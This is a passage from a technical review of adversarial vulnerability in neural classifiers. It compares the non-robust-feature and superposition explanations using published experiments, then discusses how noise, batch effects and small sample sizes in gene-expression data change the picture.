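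Ordinary training on these substitutes produced networks with good accuracy on normal test images and some resistance to attack. As a control, Ilyas and colleagues built substitutes from the features of an ordinary network. Networks trained on those also had good accuracy, but almost no robustness. The results held when the new network had a different architecture, so the substitutes did not simply encode the first network's weights.

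Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) repeated both versions on CIFAR-10 in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, with these results. The last two columns give accuracy under a targeted 100-step PGD attack.

| Training | Normal test images | ε = 3/255 | ε = 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, original images | 94.1% | 3.7% | 0.7% |
| Adversarial, original images | 87.8% | 83.2% | 61.6% |
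| Ordinary, images rebuilt from robust features | 84.5% | 42.2% | 2.0% |
| Ordinary, images rebuilt from an ordinary network's features | 81.5% | 3.4% | 2.0% |

Accuracy under the weaker attack rose from 3.7% to 42.2%, although the new network was trained without attacks. A network's fragility therefore depends partly on its training images. But nearly all of the gain disappeared under the stronger attack, so filtering the images was far from a substitute for adversarial training.

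### Training on the wrong labels

In the second experiment, Ilyas and colleagues tested whether non-robust features alone are enough to learn from. For each training image, they picked a target label, used a targeted attack to perturb the image slightly until an ordinary network gave it that label, and stored the altered image under that label. They then trained a new network from scratch on these images, nearly all of which look mislabelled to a person, and tested it on unaltered images with their correct labels.

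One version used random target classes. The other used the next class in the list, so birds were labeled "cat" and deer were labeled "dog". The second version is the harder test because the visible content is consistently paired with the wrong label. A network that learned only from what a person can see would call normal birds "cat" and get almost nothing right. To do better, it has to learn to associate the cat patterns in the perturbations with the label "cat", then find the same patterns in real cats.

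Crawford and colleagues obtained 62.0% accuracy on normal test images with random targets and 33.4% with shifted targets, compared with 10% for guessing. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, gives the original figure for shifted targets as 43.7%, with an L2 budget of 0.5.

The experiment shows that perturbations computed on one ordinary network can contain patterns that help a different network label unaltered images correctly, which accidents of the first network's weights or training sample could not do. It does not show that every adversarial perturbation contains such patterns, and Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that fragility may have other causes. It also does not measure how heavily an ordinary network relies on non-robust features when robust ones are available.

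Random targets allow another possible explanation. A perturbation towards "cat" might add a very faint version of a robust feature, such as a cat's outline, and the new network could learn from it because nothing else in the image predicts the label. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, estimated that robust features can explain at least 23.5% of accuracy out of a total of 88%. Shifted targets guard better against such leaks because the plainly visible bird in the image also predicts the label "cat", so the network doesn't have to rely on a faint outline.

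Nakkiran pointed out that the shifted-label result also implies a way to sabotage training. Suppose an attacker slightly perturbs every training image towards the next class but leaves the correct labels in place. The network then learns to connect cat patterns with the label "bird", because they occur in pictures of birds. By symmetry with the original result, it should give normal test images the previous label in the list about 43.7% of the time.

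### Shared features and transfer

If useful non-robust features belong to the data, two networks trained on similar data will probably both learn them. A perturbation that reverses these features in one network will then also reverse them in the other. This is how Ilyas and colleagues explain why perturbations transfer between networks. Their explanation fits Szegedy and colleagues' finding that perturbations transfer between networks trained on separate halves of a dataset.

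Nakkiran tested the connection by constructing perturbations that do not transfer. He trained one ResNet18, a common image network, as the target and ten more from different random starting weights. At each step his attack lowered the sum of two losses:

target network's loss for the wrong label + average loss of the other ten networks for the correct label

He therefore searched for changes that fool the target network while the other ten still classify the image correctly. He then repeated the shifted-label experiment with these perturbed images. The table compares his attack with ordinary PGD, for budgets of 8/255 in L-infinity and 2.5 in L2. The last two columns give results for a new network trained on the perturbed images and tested on normal ones.

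| Attack | Fools the target network | Fools a new network | Correct labels after training | Shifted labels after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, L-infinity | 99.6% | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Nakkiran, L-infinity | 98.6% | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |
| PGD, L2 | 99.9% | 82.5% | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Nakkiran, L2 | 99.3% | 1.7% | 2.8% | 70.8% |

The perturbations fool the target almost every time but hardly ever fool other networks, including those not used to construct them. A network trained on them learns to match the visible content to the shifted labels and learns almost nothing about the true classes. Nakkiran concluded that some adversarial perturbations are just "bugs", and that whether an attacker finds bugs or features depends on the search method.

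The extra term in his attack removes features of the target class, but it also rewards changes that raise the other ten networks' confidence in the original class. The altered bird images, all labelled "cat", may therefore contain stronger bird patterns than the originals, which would further lower accuracy on the true labels. The low transfer rates are stronger evidence for his conclusion because they do not depend on retraining.

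Ilyas and colleagues replied that they had never claimed all perturbations use predictive features, and that the ones that do are enough to show that repairing flaws in networks will not remove the problem. They also argued that Nakkiran's result strengthens the connection between transfer and predictive features, since a new network could not learn anything useful from perturbations that did not transfer. They had already compared how well networks learn from shifted-label images with how easily attacks transfer to those networks, and Nakkiran's dataset fitted the same trend.

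Ilyas et al. reported that networks trained on shifted labels follow the non-robust patterns more than the visible content, which a faint leak of robust features could not cause. Nakkiran's figures for ordinary PGD show the same result in L2 (33.2% against 27.3%) but the opposite in L-infinity (23.7% against 40.4%). Which of the two a network follows more therefore seems to depend on the attack.

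### Fragility without non-robust features

Nakkiran also constructed a task in which the data have no easily reversed pattern. Every image is all black (−1) or all white (+1), apart from noise of up to 0.1 per pixel, and a tenth of the labels are wrong. A linear classifier can separate black from white even if an attacker moves every pixel by up to 0.9. But when Nakkiran trained a ResNet18 on 10,000 of these images until it fitted 99.9% of the labels, a perturbation of only 0.01 per pixel changed its answer on almost every test image.

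The wrong labels, together with the noise that makes each image unique, make the network fragile. To fit a white image labelled "black" among nearly identical images labelled "white", the network has to change its scores very steeply between them. A network trained for only one pass through the data had not yet fitted the wrong labels and was robust. Tanay and Griffin's linear classifiers became fragile in much the same way when they fitted pure-noise images.

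Nakkiran also objects to the definition of a useful, non-robust feature. For any robust feature, one can construct a function that has the same values on all real data but varies erratically close to it. That function meets the definition, so every dataset has useful, non-robust features, and the definition cannot be used to identify which datasets cause the vulnerability. Ilyas and colleagues concede that their definition allows such constructions, including a robust feature combined with a useless fragile one. They answer that the wrong-label experiments rule these out as an explanation, because a network trained on images with the useless part reversed would not label normal images correctly.

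### How often attacks use predictive features

If both kinds of perturbation exist, the practical question is which kind attacks usually find. Crawford and colleagues measured this by training four more copies of the attacked network from different random starting weights and averaging their output probabilities. For each successful perturbation they computed

score = distance between the copies' outputs for the original and altered image ÷ average distance for two clean images with those two labels

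The distance is the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is zero for identical lists of probabilities and grows as they diverge. A score of 1 means the copies' outputs for the original and altered images differ as much as their outputs for, say, a real bird and a real cat. A score near 0 means their outputs barely change, which makes the perturbation a bug of one network. The table gives the share of successful PGD perturbations that score below 0.10 on CIFAR-10.

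| ε | Ordinary network | Adversarially trained network |
|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 64.3% | not reported |
| 3/255 | 39.6% | not reported |
| 5/255 | 14.5% | 42.8% |
| 8/255 | 0.2% | 36.6% |
| 16/255 | not reported | 24.5% |
| 32/255 | not reported | 3.5% |

On an ordinary network, most successful attacks at the smallest budget are bugs, but almost none are at the usual budget of 8/255. The share of bugs also falls on house-number photographs, from 34.7% at 3/255 to 1.2% at 16/255. For the adversarially trained network, this shift happens only at a much larger budget, though its percentages are based on fewer images because the attack fooled it less often.

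These figures show how PGD uses its budget, and bugs may still be available where the share is close to zero. Nakkiran's attack found non-transferable perturbations at 8/255 for 98.6% of images. PGD keeps lowering the loss for the target label after the image crosses the boundary, so with a large budget it adds predictive patterns even where a bug would have been enough.

The measure also doesn't distinguish features that are predictive in the data from those the copies merely share, so a flaw common to all five networks would count as a feature. To get evidence that does not depend on the copies, Crawford and colleagues took images perturbed at 16/255 and applied the random flips, crops, small rotations and colour changes that the network had seen in training. Ordinary PGD images kept the target label 95.1% of the time. Images made with Nakkiran's method kept it only 3.9% of the time, and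 85.7% went back to the correct label. This supports the distinction, because the network had learned to ignore such transformations when they affect real features. Crawford and colleagues expect no sharp boundary between the two kinds.

The measure may also explain why training on images rebuilt from robust features gave so little protection at 8/255. Only 9.6% of the perturbations that fooled the network trained on these images scored below 0.10, so bugs were not the main cause. Crawford and colleagues then rebuilt images from this network's own features, and the results looked like the randomly picked starting images, as they do for an ordinary network. The new network had apparently learned non-robust features, even though its training images came from a robust network.

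Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021), in *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird*, argue that many non-robust features are hard to separate from robust ones because they respond to small patterns that look meaningless on their own but are entangled with the patterns behind robust features. For example, an image that contains a recognisable ear also contains the fine texture that goes with ears, and a network trained in the ordinary way can use either. They distinguish these features from non-robust features that respond to quirks of the dataset and are unrelated to robust ones.

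### Whether people respond to the same patterns

Ilyas and colleagues describe adversarial vulnerability as a human-centred phenomenon because it concerns patterns that networks use and people do not notice. But people can still be affected by patterns they do not notice. Elsayed and colleagues found in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018) that perturbations which transfer strongly between networks also influence how people classify briefly shown images. Veerabadran and colleagues later found in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (2023) that perturbations made to fool networks bias people's choices in the same direction.

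Such a bias is easier to explain if the perturbations contain real information about the target class than if they only exploit accidents in a network's weights. The bias is still much weaker than the effect on networks. A person who leans slightly towards "cat" when forced to choose does not mistake a dog for a cat, and Salvatore and colleagues say the perturbations that fool networks do not fool humans.

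### Storing more features than there are dimensions

The feature account concerns patterns in the data and does not explain how a network stores them. A layer with 500 units has only 500 independent directions, but the data may contain far more useful patterns. In *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), Elhage and colleagues proposed that networks store the extra features in overlapping directions, and suggested that this could make the networks easier to attack.

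Three features in two dimensions are enough to show the idea. Draw them as arrows of length 1 at 120° to one another. The network stores an input as the sum of the arrows, each multiplied by the strength of its feature, and reads a feature back by projecting the sum onto its arrow:

reading of a feature = its own strength + sum over the other features of (strength × overlap)

The overlap between two arrows is the cosine of the angle between them, which here is −0.5. So raising one feature by 1 raises its own reading by 1 and lowers each of the other two by 0.5.

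If only the first feature is present, with a strength of 1, the readings are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. A ReLU sets the negative readings to zero, so the result is correct. If all three features have a strength of 1, the arrows cancel and every reading is 0. Overlapping storage works as long as features are sparse, meaning that few are present at once, but an attacker can create combinations that normal inputs almost never contain. If the network counts the first feature as present only when its reading exceeds 0.5, an attacker can hide that feature without changing its strength. Raising the strength of each of the other two from 0 to 0.51 lowers the first reading from 1 to 0.49.

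In this arrangement, a classifier that picks the highest reading always picks the strongest feature, because each reading equals 1.5 times the feature's own strength minus half the total strength, and subtracting the same amount from every reading doesn't change their order. With four arrows pointing right, up, left and down, the classifier can pick the wrong feature. Suppose the strengths are 1, 0.8, 0 and 0. The first two readings are also 1 and 0.8, so the classifier picks the first feature. Raising the third feature's strength to 0.3 lowers the first reading to 0.7, because their arrows point in opposite directions, and leaves the second at 0.8. The classifier now picks the second feature, although the first is still the strongest.

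With many features, small overlaps add up as small weights do in the linear explanation. If 10,000 features are stored as random directions in 500 dimensions, two of them overlap by about 0.036 on average, ignoring the sign. An attacker who changes every feature by 0.01, matching the sign of each change to the sign of the overlap, can shift one reading by about 3.6. But this assumes that the attacker can change each feature separately. If the attacker is instead limited in how far the stored vector can move, overlap gives no advantage, because moving the vector by 0.01 can't change any reading by more than 0.01. How much superposition matters in an image network therefore depends on how efficiently small pixel changes can shift many features together.

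### Experiments on toy models

Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026) tested the idea on artificial data in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, first posted in October 2025. Each input consists of several groups of numbers, one per class, and the correct label is the class whose group has the largest total. A linear network must compress the input into a hidden layer with fewer values than there are classes. The researchers could recompute the correct label after every perturbation, so they counted only predictions that were wrong for the perturbed input.

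For a limit on L2 length, the best perturbation for moving an input from class j to class k changes each input value in proportion to

(arrow of that value's class) · (arrow of k − arrow of j)

In the four-arrow example, moving from the first class to the second means lowering the first and fourth features and raising the second and third, all by equal amounts. The third and fourth features have nothing to do with either class. PGD found nearly the predicted direction, with a cosine similarity of 0.97 for 6 classes in 2 dimensions and 0.92 for 90 classes in 30 dimensions. This agreement is weak evidence because the formula for the predicted direction is the gradient of the margin in a linear network, and PGD follows gradients.

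On this task, superposition is enough to make a network vulnerable to adversarial attacks. When the hidden layer had as many values as there were classes, the network stored the classes at right angles, without superposition, and 1,000 attacks produced no adversarial example at any perturbation size tried. When the hidden layer's size was fixed, adding classes steadily reduced accuracy under attack.

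The same model could explain why attacks transfer between networks. The formula depends only on the angles between arrows, so two networks that store their features at the same angles share their best perturbations, even if one arrangement is a rotated copy of the other. Stevinson and colleagues varied how often features occurred together. When features were independent, different random starting weights led to different arrangements, and only 5% of attacks transferred. When some features came in pairs, 33% transferred. When a single cycle linked all the features, so that neighbouring classes often occurred together, training nearly always produced the same arrangement and 98% of attacks transferred.

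Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, studied a toy model that tries to reconstruct its inputs rather than classify them. The model compresses 100 features into 20 hidden units, and it stores more features when each one is rarer. The attack makes the reconstruction as bad as possible with a perturbation a tenth as long as the average input. Among 30 models trained with different levels of sparsity, those with more superposition were generally more vulnerable. However, vulnerability dipped when the models stored features in opposite pairs, so it depends on how the features are arranged as well as how many are stored.

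They then reversed the experiment by training the models on a mixture of normal and attacked inputs. At the same level of sparsity, these models stored fewer features per dimension than ordinary models. In the pair of models whose overlaps they compared, the average overlap was about twice as large in the ordinary model as in the robust one. Many of the adversarially trained models were also more robust than their amount of superposition would predict, which again suggests that some arrangements are safer than others. In the toy models, therefore, superposition and robustness affect each other.

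### Evidence from image networks

Nobody knows the full list of features in a real network, so researchers can't count them or set the amount of superposition directly. In ResNet18, Gorton and Lewis could therefore test only how adversarial training affects superposition, and they had to measure superposition through a proxy. They used sparse autoencoders, separate networks trained to rebuild a layer's activity from a few entries in a large learned dictionary. The activity should be harder to rebuild when the layer holds more features in the same space.

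For ResNet18 networks trained on ImageNet, autoencoders that could use the same number of entries made smaller reconstruction errors on more robust networks. Gorton and Lewis take this as a sign of less superposition and say they know of no other explanation. But adversarial training may also make a layer's activity simpler or more regular, and therefore easier to reconstruct, whether or not its features overlap less.

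In the last stage of the network, normal images activated an average of 126 dictionary entries, while images perturbed with PGD activated 351, as expected if the attack works by raising many overlapping features. But the fast gradient sign method, which also fools most ordinary networks, raised the average only to 128. A large rise in active features may therefore accompany a strong attack without causing the label to flip.

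Stevinson and colleagues studied vision transformers, which process an image as a grid of patches. They placed a narrow layer just before the final scores and treated each class's weights as its arrow. They used the arrows to predict which other classes' scores would rise or fall when an attack changed an image's label, for example from "truck" to "car". They then compared this prediction with the effect of the actual pixel changes, excluding the original and target classes.

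| Dataset and size of the narrow layer | Accuracy on normal images | Correlation between predicted and actual changes |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2 dimensions | 58.7% | 0.89 |
| CIFAR-10, 10 dimensions | 89.3% | 0.16 |
| CIFAR-100, 20 dimensions | 66.3% | 0.61 |
| CIFAR-100, 100 dimensions | 70.2% | 0.34 |

The prediction is good when the layer is very narrow, partly because an attack has few ways to move the stored vector in two dimensions. With one dimension per class, the correlation on CIFAR-10 almost disappears. Stronger weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, also raised the correlation without a narrow layer, from 0.14 to 0.79, as it reduced the effective number of dimensions from 29 to 6. These correlations describe the form that attacks take, but they do not show how much easier superposition makes an image network to fool.

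Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is sufficient for adversarial vulnerability but not necessary. For example, a linear classifier with two labels can be vulnerable even though it stores only one direction, which has no others to overlap with.

### Why adversarial training reduces superposition

Gorton and Lewis found that adversarial training reduces superposition in toy models but did not establish how. In *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (posted August 2026), Elimadi proposes that adversarial training makes a model abandon its non-robust features, which leaves fewer features to store in the same space. Elimadi tested this on the same kind of model, with 100 features and 20 hidden units, after choosing which features would be fragile. The test multiplied the strength of 30 features by 6 and that of the other 70 by 0.2.

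At all four levels of sparsity, the adversarially trained model dropped the 70 weak features and kept the 30 strong ones. At the two highest levels, the ordinary model dropped none, so lack of space cannot explain the difference. Elimadi had earlier found that, in models whose features all had the same strength, the dropped features tended to have more harmful overlaps than the ones that remained.

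The experiment's settings partly explain the exact match. When each feature is absent from 80% of inputs, a typical input has a length of about 13, so the attacker's budget, a tenth of that, is about 1.3. No weak feature exceeds 0.2, so the attacker can overwhelm any of them, while dropping one barely reduces the model's reconstruction accuracy. Elimadi also chose sparsity levels at which adversarial training was already known to drop more features. The experiment shows that the proposed mechanism can work when strong and weak features differ thirtyfold, but features in real images may not divide so clearly into strong and weak, and no one has yet traced the same features through adversarial training in an image network.

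If the mechanism does carry over, the two accounts describe successive steps. The data contain many weak patterns that predict the label, and ordinary training rewards the network for storing them all, which forces their directions to overlap. An attacker can then reverse a weak pattern directly or affect a strong one through the patterns whose directions overlap with it. Adversarial training prevents both by making the network discard the weak patterns, which somewhat lowers its accuracy on normal inputs.

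The accounts also explain transfer in compatible ways. A perturbation transfers to a second network if that network uses the same patterns or stores its features at similar angles, and both depend on the data the networks share. Gorton and Lewis suggest that superposition also explains the wrong-label experiment, because an attack activates combinations of features that are useful on normal images. This explanation holds only if the overlaps are similar across networks. A new network would learn little from attacks on the toy model with independent features, where 95% of attacks failed to transfer.

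The accounts differ over what makes a feature fragile. For Ilyas and colleagues, a feature's robustness depends on how far an allowed perturbation can change its value on the data. Stevinson and colleagues argue that the same feature could be robust in a network that stores it at right angles to whatever else affects the decision, and fragile in one where it overlaps. Extra room to store features could therefore make a network safer on Stevinson and colleagues' account, but on Ilyas and colleagues' account even a network with unlimited room would be fragile if it learned weak patterns. Testing this in an image network would require changing how features overlap without changing which features the network learns, and Gorton and Lewis know of no method for controlling superposition in real networks.

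## How gene-expression data differs from images

Researchers developed most of these explanations using photographs and handwritten digits, which are plentiful and fairly clean. Expression profiles are noisier, may come from fewer than a hundred patients, and measure genes whose expression levels rise and fall in groups. These differences affect how easily a label flips and what a flip means.

### Counting noise and dropout

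A sequencing machine captures only some of a cell's RNA molecules, partly at random. If it captures an average of 4 molecules of a gene, measurements of identical cells might give counts of 2, 5, 4 and 7. When captures are independent, the counts follow a Poisson distribution, whose standard deviation is the square root of its mean. A mean count of 4 has a standard deviation of 2, or 50% of the mean, while a mean count of 1,000 has one of about 32, or 3%. A well-lit camera pixel collects thousands of photons, so this random variation is small relative to its value.

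Taking logarithms does not remove this noise. The last column of the table uses the scaling for a cell with 5,000 captured molecules, where each value is the logarithm of one plus twice the count. Average counts of 1,000 occur mainly in bulk samples, for which other common scalings would give nearly the same result.

| Average count | Standard deviation | As a share of the average | Chance of a zero | Standard deviation after the logarithm |
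|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.32 | 316% | 90% | 0.33 |
| 1 | 1 | 100% | 37% | 0.71 |
| 4 | 2 | 50% | 1.8% | 0.54 |
| 1,000 | 32 | 3% | almost none | 0.03 |

The same L-infinity budget of 0.1 is three times the noise in a gene that averages 1,000 molecules, but a seventh of the noise in a gene that averages one molecule.

If 3,000 genes each have noise of about 0.7, two measurements of identical cells are typically separated by an L2 distance of 54. A classifier that labels such cells accurately must tolerate random differences of that size. A much smaller perturbation could still flip its labels if an attacker chose whether to raise or lower each gene's value.

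Dropout is the extreme case of counting noise, in which the machine captures none of an active gene's RNA and records the gene as zero. If a cell contains 10 RNA copies of a gene and the machine has a 10% chance of capturing each one, it misses all ten 35% of the time. Among 2,000 such genes, about 900 will switch between zero and a positive value from one measurement to the next. An L0 budget of 900 genes would be very large for an attacker, but the machine makes that many changes by chance. Dropout is a little like blacking out random pixels, except that it mostly affects genes with low activity.

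### Laboratories and platforms

Counting noise differs from cell to cell, so it shrinks when an analyst averages many cells. Averaging does not shrink a batch effect, because the effect shifts the same genes in the same direction in every sample from one laboratory. It resembles a universal perturbation, a single change that flips the labels of many photographs, except that nobody chose it to fool a classifier. A classifier can also learn the batch effect. If one hospital supplies most of the tumours and another most of the healthy tissue, the classifier can predict the label from a pattern left by the hospitals' equipment, and testing it on samples from the same two hospitals will not reveal the mistake.

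A simple correction is to subtract each gene's average within each dataset. Kim (2009), in *Effects of sample size on robustness and prediction accuracy*, did this with eight sets of breast tumours, and the samples no longer clustered by dataset. All eight sets came from the same type of microarray, an older technology that measures gene activity by how much RNA sticks to probes on a chip. But subtracting averages can remove real biological differences. One of the eight sets contained only tumours with oestrogen receptors, while about a third of the tumours in another set lacked them, and the correction gave both sets the same average for every gene.

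Changing the measuring technology can move samples across a decision boundary without much changing how well the classifier ranks them. *Multi-Omics Marker Analysis Enables Early Prediction of Breast Tumor Progression* describes a ten-gene rule that distinguishes non-invasive from invasive breast tumours. When the rule was trained on microarray data and tested on RNA sequencing data, it still ranked the samples almost as well, but the usual cutoff of 0.5 was no longer the best one, even though the genes were put on a common scale.

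Results from gene-expression data also depend on preprocessing. *Ensemble analyses improve signatures of tumour hypoxia and reveal inter-platform differences* compares 24 ways of preparing microarray data to separate high-risk from low-risk patients. One method gave the weakest separation on one type of microarray and the strongest on another.

### Fewer samples than genes

MNIST has 60,000 training images of 784 pixels each. Gene-expression datasets in cancer research often have more genes than patients. *Outcome signature genes in breast cancer* (Ein-Dor, Kela and colleagues, 2005) analyzed 5,852 genes in 96 patients, a normal size for the time. With so few patients, many different linear rules fit the training data perfectly.

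An example with two patients and three genes shows why. Suppose patient P has the profile (1, 0, 1) and should score +1, while patient Q has (0, 1, 1) and should score −1. The table lists three sets of weights that produce these scores and shows how two small changes affect P's score.

| Weights | Score of P | Score of Q | P after (−0.06, 0, +0.06) | P after (+0.06, 0, −0.06) | Distance from P to the boundary |
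|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, −1, 0) | 1 | −1 | 0.94 | 1.06 | 0.71 |
| (11, 9, −10) | 1 | −1 | −0.26 | 2.26 | 0.06 |
| (−9, −11, 10) | 1 | −1 | 2.14 | −0.14 | 0.06 |

All three rules agree on the training patients, so we can't use the training data to choose between them. The second rule mislabels P after the first change, and the third rule mislabels P after the opposite change.

Every rule in the table has the form (1, −1, 0) + t · (1, 1, −1), with t equal to 0, 10 or −10. The vector (1, 1, −1) is perpendicular to both profiles, so adding any multiple of it doesn't change either score. With n patients and p genes, there are at least p − n independent directions like this, or 5,756 for the breast-cancer data. If no patient's profile is a weighted sum of the others, a linear rule can also fit any labels, even random ones, so a perfect fit to the training patients is no evidence that the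 rule reflects a real pattern.

This is an extreme case of the boundary tilting that Tanay and Griffin described, because the training data do not vary at all in thousands of directions. Only a penalty on large weights limits the tilt. In the example, it would favour the first rule, which has the smallest weights and keeps P farthest from the boundary.

Single-cell datasets can have more cells than genes, but the cell count may overstate the number of independent samples. Skovorodnikov and AlKhzaimi (2024), in *FIMBA*, used 50,000 lung cells to train and test classifiers that predict whether a patient had COVID-19. The cells came from a collection covering only 26 people, 19 who had died with the disease and seven controls. Because all of a person's cells share the same label, the collection is closer to 26 independent samples than to 50,000. If a random split puts cells from the same person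 in both the training and the test set, a classifier can also score well by recognising which person a cell came from.

### Gene lists that change with the patients

The clearest evidence that many rules fit equally well comes from cancer signatures, sets of genes whose activity is supposed to predict a patient's outcome. In *Prediction of cancer outcome with microarrays*, Michiels, Koscielny and Hill (2005) reanalysed the seven largest published studies of such signatures. Each study had used one training set and one validation set, so they drew many random training sets from the same data. The selected genes depended strongly on which patients were in the training set, and five of the seven studies did no better than chance at classifying patients.

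Ein-Dor and colleagues looked for the cause within a single dataset, which ruled out differences in equipment or method. They repeatedly drew 77 of the 96 patients and listed the 70 genes most correlated with whether the cancer had spread within five years. Any two draws shared at least 58 patients, yet their lists had an average of only 33.7 genes in common. Drawing patients with repeats, to imitate independent groups, lowered the overlap to 12.2. Two random lists of 70 would share about one gene, so the lists contain some signal. But 1,234 genes were related to outcome, and the strongest had correlations of only 0.3 to 0.5. These correlations shifted by about 0.1 from one group of patients to another, which is enough to reshuffle the ranking.

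Classifiers built from seven other sets of 70 lower-ranked genes, including the set ranked 701 to 770, predicted outcome as well as the one built from the top 70. The test set had only 19 patients, so one more error would raise the error rate by about 5 percentage points. Across 1,000 random splits into training and test sets, however, more than 70% of the training sets yielded at least one lower-ranked set that matched the top 70.

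A follow-up, *Thousands of samples are needed to generate a robust gene list* (Ein-Dor, Zuk and Domany, 2006), estimated how many patients a stable list would need. Kim reports that, for breast cancer, the estimate was 500 to 800 patients for two lists to share 20% of their genes, and 2,000 to 3,000 for them to share half. Kim's pooled data from 1,372 samples fit this estimate. Lists of 100 genes overlapped by 1.33% with 100 patients and by 16.56% with 600.

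Kim then tested whether rules that use different genes still give patients the same label, and they usually did. Rules trained on 100 patients agreed on 83.3% of test patients, and rules trained on 500 agreed on 96.52%. Some of that agreement arises because the training sets came from one pool, so any two sets of 500 shared about two-fifths of their patients. Rules can also agree on a wrong label, and even the best method mislabelled about 35% of test patients on average.

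Gene-expression signatures from different research groups can perform about equally well and still disagree on individual samples. *A comprehensive analysis of prognostic signatures reveals the high predictive capacity* compares nine such signatures, and for half of the samples at least one disagrees with the rest. Because there are nine, each needs to disagree only occasionally to produce that figure. If each signature independently differed from the common answer on 7.4% of samples, half of the samples would have some disagreement, but any two signatures would still agree on 86% of samples.

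All these comparisons use unaltered profiles from real patients. They show that rules with different weights can agree on ordinary profiles, but not how those rules would classify altered ones.

### Random genes that predict survival

Venet, Dumont and Detours (2011), in *Most Random Gene Expression Signatures Are Significantly Associated with Breast Cancer Outcome*, tested how much can be learned about biology from a successful signature. They began with three signatures that should be unrelated to breast cancer, including one for the effect of laughter after a meal on blood cells and one for social defeat in mice. All three were significantly associated with survival among 295 patients.

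They then compared each of 47 published breast-cancer signatures with 1,000 random gene sets of the same size. Twenty-eight of the signatures were not significantly better than the random sets, and 11 were worse than the median random set. More than 90% of random sets with over 100 genes were associated with survival at the 5% significance level, as were 26% of single genes.

This happens because cell division affects a large part of the expression profile. Tumours whose cells divide quickly tend to be more dangerous, and 58% of the measured genes were correlated with an index of cell division. A large random set of genes almost always includes many of these, and combining them strengthens their shared signal while their separate noise cancels. When Venet and colleagues adjusted the data for the index, nearly all of the association with survival disappeared, for both published and random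 signatures. Removing the known cell-cycle genes from a signature was not enough, because many other genes carry the same information.

In reply, *A Tumor initiating cell-enriched prognostic signature for HER2+:ERα− breast cancer* points out that the three unrelated signatures had weak effects and that Venet and colleagues tested them on only one group of patients. The test also counted associations with either better or worse outcomes, whereas a biological signature predicts a specific direction. These objections matter for the laughter and mouse signatures, but they matter less for the main comparison, which Venet and colleagues repeated on a second group of patients. In that comparison, only 29% to 40% of the published signatures beat the best 5% of random sets, depending on the group and the measure of outcome.

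A later paper, *Significant random signatures reveals new biomarker for breast cancer*, builds on this result by searching 48,000 random signatures for useful genes. The effect may be much weaker in other cancers. *A multi-gene signature predicts outcome in patients with pancreatic ductal adenocarcinoma* reports that of more than 5 million random signatures, only 1,138 predicted outcome in each of three groups of patients, and none did in a fourth. This test is far stricter than the one Venet and colleagues used, so the two rates are not directly comparable.

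### Small but implausible, large but ordinary

Because genes vary together, the size of a perturbation is a poor guide to whether a real cell could have the resulting expression profile. Suppose 100 cell-cycle genes each have a standard deviation of 1, and every pair has a correlation of 0.95. The table compares three changes using the Mahalanobis distance, which accounts for these correlations.

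| Change | L2 | L-infinity | Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 genes rise by 1 | 10 | 1 | 1.0 |
| One gene rises by 1 | 1 | 1 | 4.4 |
| Half rise by 0.3 and half fall by 0.3 | 3 | 0.3 | 13.4 |

The first change is the longest, but it is ordinary because a cell raises all these genes together when it starts to divide. The second is a tenth as long but much more unusual. The other 99 genes predict the remaining one to within about 0.22, so a rise of 1 in that gene alone is 4.4 times the usual error. The third change has the smallest L-infinity size and is the least plausible. A sign-based attack can easily produce a similar change because it ignores which genes normally move together.

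Counting noise can hide the fact that a gene has risen without the genes it normally varies with. If the gene averages only 4 molecules, its measurement noise is about 0.54, and a jump of 1 is less than twice its usual deviation from the value those other genes predict. A profile may therefore be implausible as biology but quite plausible as a measurement. Biologically implausible changes are easier to distinguish from noise in bulk samples, where counts are high.

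Pixels vary together, as genes do, but in a simpler pattern. Brightening a whole photograph by 20 grey levels changes it more than adding one bright pixel to a dark wall, but the single pixel is more unusual. Neighbouring pixels tend to be similar in almost every photograph, so a designer can build that pattern into a network. The order of genes in a profile usually doesn't indicate which ones vary together. Skovorodnikov and AlKhzaimi folded the list of genes into a near-square grid so that a convolutional network could process it as an image, but each gene's neighbours in the grid depended on the order of the list. Analysts have to use data to estimate which genes vary together, and these relationships can differ between tissues.

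Whether a plausible change in gene expression should alter the label depends on what the label describes. A skin cell that starts to divide is still a skin cell, so its cell-type label should stay the same. But a breast tumour that starts to divide faster may well have a worse prognosis, and if so, a classifier that predicts prognosis should change its output.

There is no standard perturbation budget, ε, that takes all this into account. Sadria, Layton and Bader (2023), in *Adversarial training improves model interpretability in single-cell RNA-seq analysis*, chose one by increasing ε on simulated cells until the classifier lost much of its accuracy, while checking that the groups of cells stayed intact on a two-dimensional map. Values between 1 and 1.2 met both conditions, and 3.2 distorted the map. The map shows whether similar cells still lie together, but not whether the expression values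 within each cell are still consistent with one another. Because they chose the budget partly for the attack's success, that success is weak evidence that the classifier is unusually fragile.

### Which explanations should carry over

The linear explanation also applies to any linear rule that uses many genes, because the arithmetic does not depend on what the numbers measure. As with images, it does not show whether the total shift is large compared with the difference between the classes. One could test this by training classifiers on panels of 50, 500 and 5,000 genes and comparing changes whose signs are chosen to flip the label with changes whose signs are random, at the same ε. If the added genes carry little information about the label, the chosen changes should flip more labels as the panel grows.

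Boundary tilting should affect expression data more than images, because small datasets leave many directions unconstrained. If tilting is the main cause of the fragility, training on more patients or using the right penalty on weights should move the boundary away from the data without lowering accuracy on new patients. If neither helps, the fragility has another cause.

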